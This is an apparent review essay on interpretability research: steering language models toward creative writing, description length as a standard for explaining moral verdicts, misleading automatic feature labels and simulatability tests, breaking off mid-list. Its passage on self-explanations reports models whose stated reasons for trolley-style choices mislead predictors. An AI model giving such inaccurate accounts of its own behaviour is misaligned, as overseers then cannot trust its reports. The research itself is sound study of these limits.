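It may be impossible to make a story more original without changing anything else, since an original story may need unusual words. Researchers can compare stories steered toward originality with stories whose words are just as unusual but were produced by intervening on vocabulary alone. If readers find the steered stories more original, vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

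### Why novelty needs a second measure

Adding noise is an easy way to make text more novel, which is why random lists of nouns do so well on the Divergent Association Task. Suppose a model's stories average 2 out of 5 for novelty and 4 for quality, while random words score 5 and 1. A steering vector that made the model write random words instead of a story a fifth of the time would raise average novelty to 2.6 and lower average quality to 3.4, so it would look like a success to anyone who measured only novelty.

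Strong steering can also make text worse. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found text harder to understand as the steering strength rose, especially with vectors for disgust and surprise. *Beyond Multiple Choice* reports that high strengths reduce the quality of summaries.

Researchers therefore need to measure both value and novelty at several steering strengths. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plots the intended effect of each steering method against the quality of the text. Some methods kept quality high mainly because they changed very little. A method is better only if it produces a larger effect at the same quality, or higher quality with the same effect.

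*Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) steered a model away from the "obvious" tokens that a small auxiliary module predicted, at a range of temperatures. A judge model rated 96 stories per setting on 21 criteria. Its ratings for overall impression were best with slight steering, but its scores for "overwrought" and "purple prose" also tended to rise. Model judges of creativity are often unreliable, so these results need confirmation from human readers.

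### A direction for "creative" and "boring"

In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in Llama 3 8B that separates creative from boring writing. They had GPT-4o write an uncreative version of each of 500 story prompts, then made a steering vector from the two sets of prompts and added it at layer 8 while Llama wrote.

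A human annotator and the larger Llama 3 70B both tended to judge stories written with the direction more creative than those written without it, with agreement above 70%. Llama 3 8B was a poor judge of its own stories, although its hidden states distinguished the two kinds of prompt well.

The direction may represent something simpler than creativity, such as eventful plots. In one original prompt, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo, while in the uncreative version it delivers the cargo without incident. Several other pairs also differ in whether anything happens. In a published example, the unsteered model discusses the prompt and asks the user a question, while the steered model starts telling a story. An annotator could reasonably prefer the story without finding its ideas original. Olson and colleagues say that their direction is closely tied to the subject matter of creative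 writing.

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) used probes to find layers whose hidden states predicted whether a model would solve a programming problem with techniques absent from human solutions. Amplifying the five most predictive layers and suppressing the five least predictive made the solutions more unusual without making them less correct. In Llama 8B, the same intervention also made stories more diverse while largely preserving their coherence and adherence to the prompt.

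That transfer from programming to fiction is interesting, but the measure of diversity for stories was

diversity = product of (different word sequences ÷ all word sequences), for sequences of two, three and four words

A story scores higher if it repeats fewer phrases, even if its plot is a cliché. Shorter stories also tend to score higher, because they have less room to repeat phrases.

### CreativityNeuro and its human ratings

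Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed the weights of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters instead of adding a vector to their hidden states. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on ten instructions that invite creativity, such as "Surprise me", and ten that do not, such as "Be precise".
2. For each set, give every weight an importance score: the size of the weight multiplied by the size of its input, summed over all tokens.
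3. Select the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others.
4. Increase the selected weights by a fixed percentage.

On the Divergent Association Task, the altered models scored, on average, at the 94.1st percentile of humans. Activation steering reached the 93.9th, using a vector built from the difference between high- and low-scoring answers to the same task. Both scored higher than prompting or changing the sampling settings.

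Schapiro and colleagues then recruited 720 people to rate answers to two more open-ended tasks. One was to think of unusual uses for a common object, and the other was to design a challenge for a game show. The table gives the average effect of CreativityNeuro in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium:

| Task | Rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | Originality | +0.36 |
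| Unusual uses | Surprise | +0.43 |
| Game show challenge | Originality | +0.40 |
| Game show challenge | Creativity | +0.24 |

Activation steering did not reliably improve these ratings, but it reduced the similarity among a model's unusual uses by 6.6%, compared with 2.4% for CreativityNeuro. A model can therefore give more varied answers without people finding them more original.

These results don't establish that changing weights is generally better than changing hidden states. The steering vector came from lists of nouns, so it may have captured how to do that one task. Schapiro and colleagues also built vectors from the instructions CreativityNeuro used, but these did no better than prompting on the word task. They tested only a standard form of activation steering, and other forms might transfer better.

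The main difficulty is that the altered models' unusual uses became less useful. Originality and usefulness were already negatively correlated (−0.49) in the unaltered models' answers, so CreativityNeuro may only have moved the models along an existing trade-off. To check this, Schapiro and colleagues measured how far the best answers extended the available combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness. CreativityNeuro increased this measure by 15.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so it is unclear whether the method produces more originality for a given level of usefulness.

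The altered models also scored an average of 3.13 percentage points lower on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by sparing weights that were important for MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of altered weights, yet MMLU scores fell by a further 0.71 points. They suggest that the same weights support divergent thinking and factual knowledge, but acknowledge that a flaw in their importance score may explain the result. If the score is flawed, it is also poor evidence that the selected weights are specific to creativity.

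### Neurons and features that mark literary prose

A part of the model that responds to literary prose may not help produce it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, by comparing how its neurons responded to Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to an imitation by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) responded differently to the two texts, so the comparison did little to narrow the search for neurons that help produce literary prose. The paper also reports the size of the largest difference inconsistently, as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

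Enkhbayar then removed some of the neurons that best distinguished literary prose from one layer while the model wrote. If these neurons produced literary style, the text's style score should have fallen. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, but removing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997. He concludes that neurons that mark literary prose may interfere with writing it.

The score, however, combines only the proportion of short words, the length of sentences and the density of commas, so a rambling sentence of short words could score well. Amplifying neurons associated with Melville also led to shorter words, longer sentences and more commas. The amplified and removed sets were not identical, but disruption is a plausible explanation when opposite interventions move a score in the same direction. The prompts also came from *Bartleby*, and the unaltered model's continuation of the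 opening closely follows Melville's words, so some interventions may have disrupted the model's memory of the story rather than its style.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides better evidence that detecting something and producing it are different functions. Arad and colleagues gave each sparse autoencoder feature they studied in two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures whether the feature responds to the words it is associated with, and the output score measures whether amplifying it makes the model more likely to write them. Few features scored highly on both. Amplifying a feature that detected "primary" eventually made the model repeat "school", whereas amplifying one with a high output score for "hair" led to a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Selecting features by their output scores made steering two to three times as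 effective.

In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between the hidden states for positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked across 50 behaviours.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, separated correlation from intervention in a model they had trained to write novels. They first had a language model mark where 3,600 generated texts expressed themes and techniques from a list of 1,632, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active there. This search is correlational. They then tested whether each feature made a fitting next word more likely than an alternative, for example "conflict" rather than "peace". The support score is the amount by which removing the feature lowers the logarithm of the odds between the two words:

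| Feature or group of features | Average support | Tests with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory paragraphs | 0.016 | 53% |

A score of 0.847 means that the odds of the fitting word are multiplied by about 2.3, while a score of 0.016 means that they increase by less than 2%. The group for explanatory paragraphs was the largest, with 216 tests, but had almost no effect on average. Its association with a kind of writing was therefore much clearer than its causal role.

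Even the conflict feature has passed only a narrow test. A model's preference for "conflict" over "peace" as the next word doesn't mean it will write a story with a well-constructed conflict, and high stakes are a convention of popular fiction. To show that the feature controls storytelling, Zierstek and colleagues would have to change it throughout the writing of a story and have readers compare the results.

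### When style and moral tone move together

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, tried to steer the moral tone of fiction. They made one vector from passages associated with Steven Spielberg's films, which they describe as optimistic and redemptive, and another from passages associated with Martin Scorsese's darker films. They mixed the two in different proportions while a 14-billion-parameter model wrote scenes about a moral choice.

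The scenes did not become steadily darker as the share of Scorsese increased, as they should have if the vectors controlled moral tone precisely. At moderate steering strength, they were darkest with 25% Scorsese (−0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1) and about neutral with 100%. At a higher strength, every mixture scored close to zero. Strong steering towards Scorsese also shortened the scenes, and most settings produced almost no dialogue. Some strongly steered mixtures averaged 280 to 305 tokens per sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the limit of 200 tokens per scene.

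The experiment could not separate moral tone from style, because the two directors' passages differ in both. The classifier that scored moral tone had the same problem, since its training data included passages contrasting the directors. Mixing the vectors also weakened the steering. Their cosine similarity was 0.29, so an equal mixture had a length of about 0.80, compared with 1 for either vector alone. This may explain why mixtures produced more coherent text at high strengths. A cleaner experiment would rescale the mixtures to length 1 and use hopeful and bleak scenes in the same style.

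### Generative Causal Mediation

Literary style is spread over many tokens, so patching experiments that measure the effect on one word can miss it. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the effect on a complete response.

They start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and record the model's response to each. They then patch one attention head's output from the verse prompt into the run on the prose prompt. Without generating new text, they calculate how probable the patched model finds the two recorded responses:

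indirect effect = log probability of the verse response − log probability of the prose response

They repeat this for every head, average over 50 pairs of prompts and steer the heads with the largest effects. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so small effects accumulate. If a head makes each of 100 tokens 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about seven times as likely (1.02^100 ≈ 7.2).

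Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on three models. Steering counted as successful only if a judge model gave the response full marks for being in verse, relevant and fluent. The table shows the average success rate over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, when they steered by adding the average difference between verse and prose:

| How they chose the heads | Qwen 14B | OLMo 13B | SOLAR 10.7B |
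|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Causal Mediation | 28% | 34% | 46% |
| Probes | 17% | 12% | 15% |
| At random | 17% | 11% | 13% |

The averages are low partly because they include settings that were much too weak or too strong. Generative Causal Mediation's advantage over probes depends on the steering method. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their average for verse, probes did better in Qwen (45% against 20%) and SOLAR (33% against 13%). On a separate set of creative writing prompts, the best settings succeeded 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the model.

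For some models and tasks, steering all attention heads worked as well as steering only the right ones, so control does not always require finding the right heads. Finding them matters more for explanation. For example, *What's the plan?* found that two heads in Gemma 2 9B carry much of the rhyme signal.

Any difference between the example texts can affect a head's score. A head can score well by favouring line breaks or words such as "river", for example, because these also distinguish the recorded poem from the prose. The judge assessed only whether the response was in verse, so doggerel would pass. To study originality, researchers would need pairs of original and conventional stories with the same length, genre and range of vocabulary. They would also need several stories of each kind per prompt, so that the result did not depend on one author's choice of words.

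### Whether any result isolates creativity

None of these studies isolates creativity. CreativityNeuro comes closest, because people rated the answers and the effect carried over to new tasks. It did better than different sampling settings on the word task, so temperature is unlikely to explain that result, but the human ratings did not include this comparison. The game show prompt asked for three or four sentences, which limited differences in length but did not remove them. The ratings don't separate original ideas from unusual vocabulary or a more elaborate style. The answers also became less useful, so it is unclear whether they were more creative in Boden's sense.

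Xu and Sun's test with competing vectors could help to settle this. Researchers would build one intervention for originality and others for length, rare words, ornate style and eventful plots, and adjust the temperature to match the variety of the texts produced by the originality intervention. Readers who did not know which intervention produced each text would rate its originality and value separately. There would be good evidence that an intervention controls creativity if it raised originality more than every alternative did, without lowering value, in stories and poems as well as lists of nouns.

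## Description length as a standard

A complete list of a model's verdicts makes no mistakes about those verdicts, but it explains nothing. Testing on new cases exposes a plain list, but it may not expose a rule that has acquired a special clause for every awkward case. The standard of short description penalises both by counting bits:

total length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its mistakes

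In a two-part code for a model's verdicts, a sender and a receiver have the same dilemmas, but only the sender knows the verdicts. The sender transmits a rule, followed by a list of the dilemmas where the rule's verdict differs from the model's. If there are only two possible verdicts, the receiver reverses the rule's answer on those dilemmas. By the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one for which the rule and the list are shortest in total.

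### A worked example

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k exceptions from n dilemmas, so it takes log₂ C(n, k) bits to say which ones they are. Suppose a 200-bit rule gets 5% of a model's verdicts wrong, and a 500-bit rule gets 1% wrong:

| Verdicts | Rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 50 | 282 | 482 |
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 10 | 78 | 578 |
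| 10,000 | 200 bits | 500 | 2,858 | 3,058 |
| 10,000 | 500 bits | 100 | 803 | 1,303 |

The short rule wins on 1,000 verdicts and the long rule wins on 10,000. The sender pays for the rule once but pays for exceptions throughout the data, so the long rule's extra 300 bits are worth it from about 1,465 verdicts onwards. (The totals leave out the few bits that say how many exceptions there are.)

By the same arithmetic, if a rule has 50 exceptions in 1,000 verdicts, a new 40-bit clause has to correct at least ten of them to shorten the total description. The rule also has to give a shorter description than always predicting the model's most common verdict. If the model answers "wrong" on 800 of the 1,000 dilemmas, the rule "always wrong" needs about 717 bits for its exceptions. A 600-bit rule with 50 exceptions is right 95% of the time, but its total is longer, at 882 bits.

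Under this standard, which explanation is better depends on how many verdicts a researcher has collected. Favouring shorter rules is sensible caution when data are scarce, because extra clauses may only fit chance patterns. But it is usually easy to ask a model thousands more questions. With enough verdicts, the length of the rule hardly matters, and the standard comes close to ranking explanations by error rate alone.

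### The choice of language

The short rule, "wrong if it harms someone", takes 200 bits at eight bits per character, but that is enough only for a receiver who already knows what counts as harm. If the sender had to add a 1,000-bit definition, the short rule's total on 1,000 verdicts would rise from 482 to 1,482 bits. The longer rule would then have the lower total if it needed no such definition.

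Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define description length relative to a background theory. They distinguish it from parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, and from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant matters little when the data run to millions of bits, but it could easily exceed the 300 bits that separate the two rules.

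A researcher must also decide what the receiver should be able to reconstruct. The rules above describe only verdicts, but a mechanistic explanation has to describe the model's internal parts too.

### Codes for hidden states and parameters

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the two-part code to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the learned set of features once, then says which features are active at each token and how strongly. The cost per token is at most about

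active features × (bits per strength + log₂ of the number of features)

Describing one token's hidden state with a typical SAE on GPT-2 takes 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the state's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. The comparison also omits the features themselves, which would take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The savings per token would offset this after roughly 39,000 tokens.

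At the opposite extreme, an SAE could have a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a description length of 13,993 bits per token for this case, but that seems to be a mistake, since their formula gives about 2,006. Their own SAE still has a shorter description, but by much less.

Description length can also show when a combined feature is worthwhile. Suppose theft and need each occur in 10% of stories. An SAE could have one feature for each, or three features: theft alone, need alone, and both together. Using three features always means fewer are active on average, so a penalty on active features favours that option. But if theft and need are independent, two features take 0.94 bits per story and three take 0.95, so the combined feature isn't worthwhile. If they occur together in 8% of stories, three features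 take 0.69 bits. When Ayonrinde and colleagues chose the SAE with the shortest description for images of handwritten digits, its features looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more active features had learned small fragments, and those with fewer had learned nearly whole digits.

A short description of the hidden states can still include information that the model never uses. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by describing the parameters instead. They divided the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple components, only a few of which should be needed for any given input.

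Needing few components per input is not enough, because a lookup table can meet that standard too. Someone could invent a separate component for every input, designed only to reproduce the model's output there, so that each input needs just one. Counting the bits needed to state the components would expose the table, because the number of components grows with the data. Bushnaq and colleagues instead exclude such tables by requiring that removing any combination of the unneeded components leaves the output nearly unchanged. Their own components only partly meet this requirement. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

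They also acknowledge that a short list of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. There is no general measure yet of how simple a computation is.

### Short proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures brevity by the length of a proof that a model is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. The longest such proof runs the model on every input and requires no understanding. A shorter proof uses an explanation to cover many inputs at once, and assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

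They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it. The models' true accuracy averaged 99.9%.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's pathways separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
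| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The gap between guaranteed and true accuracy plays a role similar to that of the list of exceptions in a two-part code. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, so the method rewards faithfulness as well as brevity. But the method measures running time rather than the length of a statement, and a short program can take a long time to run.

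This method has helped to settle the dispute between the two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Both concern networks that learn to combine permutations, such as two successive shuffles of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not derive a useful guarantee from either explanation. They then found structure that both earlier teams had missed and used it to build a third explanation that partly unifies the other two. For 45% of the networks, the new explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, and computing it took a third of the time needed to check every input. This is good evidence for the new explanation in those networks, but weaker evidence against the older ones, because someone might still derive a better proof from them.

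The method is hard to extend to language models. Each part of a network has small errors with no known pattern, and a proof must allow for them combining in the worst possible way, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs without writing each one by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The guarantee for an entire 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories was still worthless, partly because several features affect the same neuron. An extra training penalty raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

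There is no agreed standard of accuracy for moral verdicts, but a proof could guarantee how often the model gives the verdict that the explanation predicts. The proof would also need a precisely defined set of inputs, such as every dilemma that a template can produce. Such a set would exclude most of the ways people describe moral problems.

### Whether moral verdicts can be compressed

Some philosophers doubt that any short rule in non-moral terms could cover moral verdicts. In 1981, John McDowell argued that the acts a moral term applies to might have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms, though he accepted that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Väyrynen discusses this as the shapelessness thesis in *Shapelessness in Context*. If the thesis is true of "wrong", people who lacked the concept could study any number of wrong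 acts and still not know how to classify the next one.

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is a related view. On one common reading, it holds that there are few or no true moral principles, because whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the situation. Keeping a promise is usually right, but perhaps not if the promise was to do something immoral. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that this commits particularists to shapelessness, the view that right acts have no natural property in common. If all right acts shared a natural property, such as maximising happiness, a principle would link that property to rightness. Dancy himself objects to defining his view this way.

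Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend the opposite view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. In their example, breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. They argue that there must be a pattern where a particularist might see an endless series of exceptions, because people learn moral concepts from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. The pattern may be very complex and may take the form "has this property, or that one, or a third".

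Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has produced one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that people can follow a pattern without being able to state it, as speakers do with grammar. Tsu replies that Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then have to explain how people learn the pattern.

A long code would not settle the dispute over shapelessness. Väyrynen points out that shapelessness means there is no pattern even in principle, and a pattern too complex for anyone to express is still a pattern. He also argues that many non-moral terms may be shapeless in the same way. For example, there may be no way to say what all pains have in common without psychological terms. If so, shapelessness is not unique to morality.

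### What a finite network adds

A language model's weights, together with the instructions for running them, are a finite description of every probability it will assign. The weights of a model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits. The model's verdicts therefore have a pattern that covers even dilemmas nobody has written yet. This gives some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because it shows that a finite system can learn from examples and give sensible verdicts on new cases even when nobody can state its rule.

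But human brains are also finite, as particularists already knew. McDowell's thesis concerns which acts are wrong, not which acts some system calls wrong, and a model could follow a perfectly regular pattern and still be mistaken. Sixteen billion bits are also not a moral principle in any ordinary sense. The model's input is also partly moral, since words such as "cruel" and "betrayed" carry moral judgements, and the training data contain many verdicts that people reached using moral concepts.

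A network is more useful for measuring how well verdicts compress. Researchers can add clauses to a rule written in non-moral terms and check whether each one shortens the encoding of the verdicts by more bits than it takes to state. Agrawal and colleagues built a readable model of the human choices in the Moral Machine data, and after four rounds of additions it matched a neural network's accuracy. Those choices evidently compress well, but each scenario consisted of a few characters from a fixed list, which left little room for new considerations, so open-ended dilemmas would be a fairer test.

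Researchers could also compare how long a rule for a model's verdicts is in different vocabularies. The rule might be short if it can refer to a feature for cruelty, but extremely long if it has to describe cruel acts in non-moral terms. Someone sympathetic to McDowell would expect roughly this result, but it would not prove shapelessness, because the network computes the feature from text by a finite procedure.

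### Random choice in creative text

If a model always gives the same verdict on a dilemma, a perfect explanation leaves no exceptions to record, but for creative text it still leaves the random choice of tokens, which took 300 bits in the earlier example of a 200-token passage. A thousand such passages would need 300,000 bits however well a researcher understood the model, so a long total does not mean that the explanation is poor.

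The useful quantity is how many of the avoidable bits an explanation saves:

share saved = (baseline bits − bits using the explanation) ÷ (baseline bits − bits using the model's own probabilities)

Suppose encoding a passage takes 400 bits with another language model as the baseline, 100 of them avoidable, and 340 bits with the explanation. The explanation saves 60 of the 100 avoidable bits, or 60%. Over 1,000 passages it saves 60,000 bits, so it would be worth having even if it took 30,000 bits to state. Raising the temperature would increase the total length, but that alone would not be a reason to rate the explanation lower.

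A text that compresses well does not necessarily have a short explanation. A poem full of stock phrases takes few bits to transmit, but explaining how a model came to write it may take as many bits as explaining how it wrote an original one.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can fit a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of the network's connections that links the inputs to the output.

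They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as combinations of simple logical steps, an average of about 536 each. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further. The reduction is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, but nobody can list all the possible explanations of a model that large.

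Choosing the shortest explanation is the obvious remedy, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single one out. The two algorithms they tested show why:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

If negation adds no length, both take three steps. If every "not" adds a bit, the first is shorter. In a language that already has a word for "exclusive or", both reduce to one step. Even a real difference in length may mean little, because under the common assumption that an explanation of L bits has a prior probability proportional to 2^−L, a one-bit advantage makes an explanation only twice as probable as its rival.

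Wu and colleagues had more success because the explanations they compared accounted for different amounts of the network's behaviour. In the "exclusive or" network, every surviving explanation gives the right outputs, so none has exceptions. The explanations can therefore be compared only by the length of their statements, which depends most on the choice of language.

Brevity becomes more useful if researchers require the code to describe the network's hidden states, or the result of each patching experiment, as well as its outputs. For the verdict on stealing medicine, an explanation that named the wrong attention heads might predict every ordinary answer correctly, but it would need a long list of exceptions for the model's answers when researchers patch those heads.

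## Whether people must be able to understand the explanation

A short explanation can still be impossible to understand, because a few hundred bits may refer to features that nobody can describe. The standard of intelligibility is also ambiguous, since people may want any of three things from an explanation:

- It is readable if a person can follow what it claims about the model.
- It is usable if a person can answer new questions about the model with its help.
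- It is convincing if a person who has seen it believes that it is right.

An explanation can be convincing without being readable or usable. Suppose a model approves of stealing medicine for a dying child, and researchers explain why with a diagram of 300 features, thousands of arrows and a cluster labelled "compassion". Nobody can trace a path through the diagram or use it to work out what the model would say if the child had only a cold. Many people would still believe the explanation because the label fits the verdict and the diagram looks thorough.

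Explanations can also be readable and convincing but barely help people predict what a model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people factual yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. When people also saw GPT-4's own explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. GPT-4 is an old model, and these explanations did not describe its internal parts, but the result is a good reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied readers are.

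### Labels that imply too much

A false sense of understanding is a particular risk when explaining moral and creative behaviour. We already explain people's moral verdicts by their compassion, so a feature labelled "compassion" immediately seems to explain a model's verdict. The word implies noticing that someone is suffering, caring about it and wanting to help, but the evidence may show only that the feature is active on passages about illness. Similarly, a feature labelled "poetic imagery" might respond only to rare adjectives.

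Researchers rarely write these labels themselves, because there are too many features. Instead, they give a language model passages on which a feature is active, and it generates a description. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. This tests what activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the output.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce findings that Anthropic had published about features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. The basic findings held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's favourite drink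 from a margarita to coffee. A more abstract feature, for regret and sadness, also behaved as its label suggested. Other labels were misleading:

| Automatic label | How the feature behaved |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Also active on "coffin"; suppressing it led the model to write words such as "casket" instead |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
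| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on "exposure" in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Accountability and oversight in institutions | Active on about 94% of all tokens |

Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different inputs and changed the output in different ways. Even a feature with a reasonable label could have odd effects. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only with stronger amplification.

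Ronge and colleagues present selected examples, so their results don't show what proportion of labels are wrong. The labels came from o4-mini, an older model, and a better one might have detected the coffins. But mistakes about moral features would be harder to notice. If o4-mini had labelled the "Morocco" feature "morality", a test on sentences containing "morals" would have seemed to confirm the label.

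Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, studied moral judgement using automatically generated descriptions of neurons from Transluce, an organisation that builds interpretability tools. They gave the model 54 moral prompts, including 31 variants of the trolley problem in two groups, and recorded which neurons were unusually active. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm", "safety" or "bias". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used the word in an unrelated sense.

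By this rule, about 5% of recorded neurons were ethics-related in every group of prompts. In the trolley variants, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third among all neurons, compared with ninth in the other two groups. When the model was asked to rank moral foundations, the most active ethics-related neuron came 78th, although the prompt was full of moral vocabulary.

Dasdan and colleagues warn against concluding that ethics plays only a small part in the model's verdicts, or that it plays a larger part in trolley problems. Neurons with medical or legal descriptions may contribute to a sound judgement about a medical or legal dilemma, and a neuron's high rank doesn't show that it influences the verdict.

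Dasdan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not verify the descriptions on these prompts, intervene on any neurons, or include non-moral prompts for comparison. The last omission is especially serious, because ethics-related neurons might also make up 5% of those activated by prompts about train timetables. The data do not separate activity on the prompt from activity on the answer, so some neurons may have responded to moral words in the model's answer. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt, and two prompts that differed only in spacing shared just six of their ten most active neurons. The study suggests hypotheses to test, but it doesn't explain any verdict.

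### Simulatability tests

Researchers can use a simulatability test to find out whether an explanation is usable. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version with two phases. In the first, a predictor, which can be a person or a language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's new answer. In the second, the predictor also sees the explanation. If the explanation is usable, the second prediction should be more accurate.

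Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report some of the most encouraging recent results. They tested the explanations that 18 models gave for their own answers on seven datasets, including dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Their measure is

normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. The models' explanations produced normalized gains of 11% to 37%, or accuracy increases of about 4 to 11 percentage points. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new answer wrong after reading them.

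One misleading explanation concerned a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid active intervention because the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Each answer came from a single run, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that models can answer the same question differently from run to run, so the reversal could be chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance less likely.

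These explanations are a model's own account of its behaviour, which may not match what happens inside it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested descriptions of hidden states instead. They first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour in other models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

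Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. It made these predictions with and without one of three tools:

- labels of sparse autoencoder features
- natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in words
- activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about hidden states

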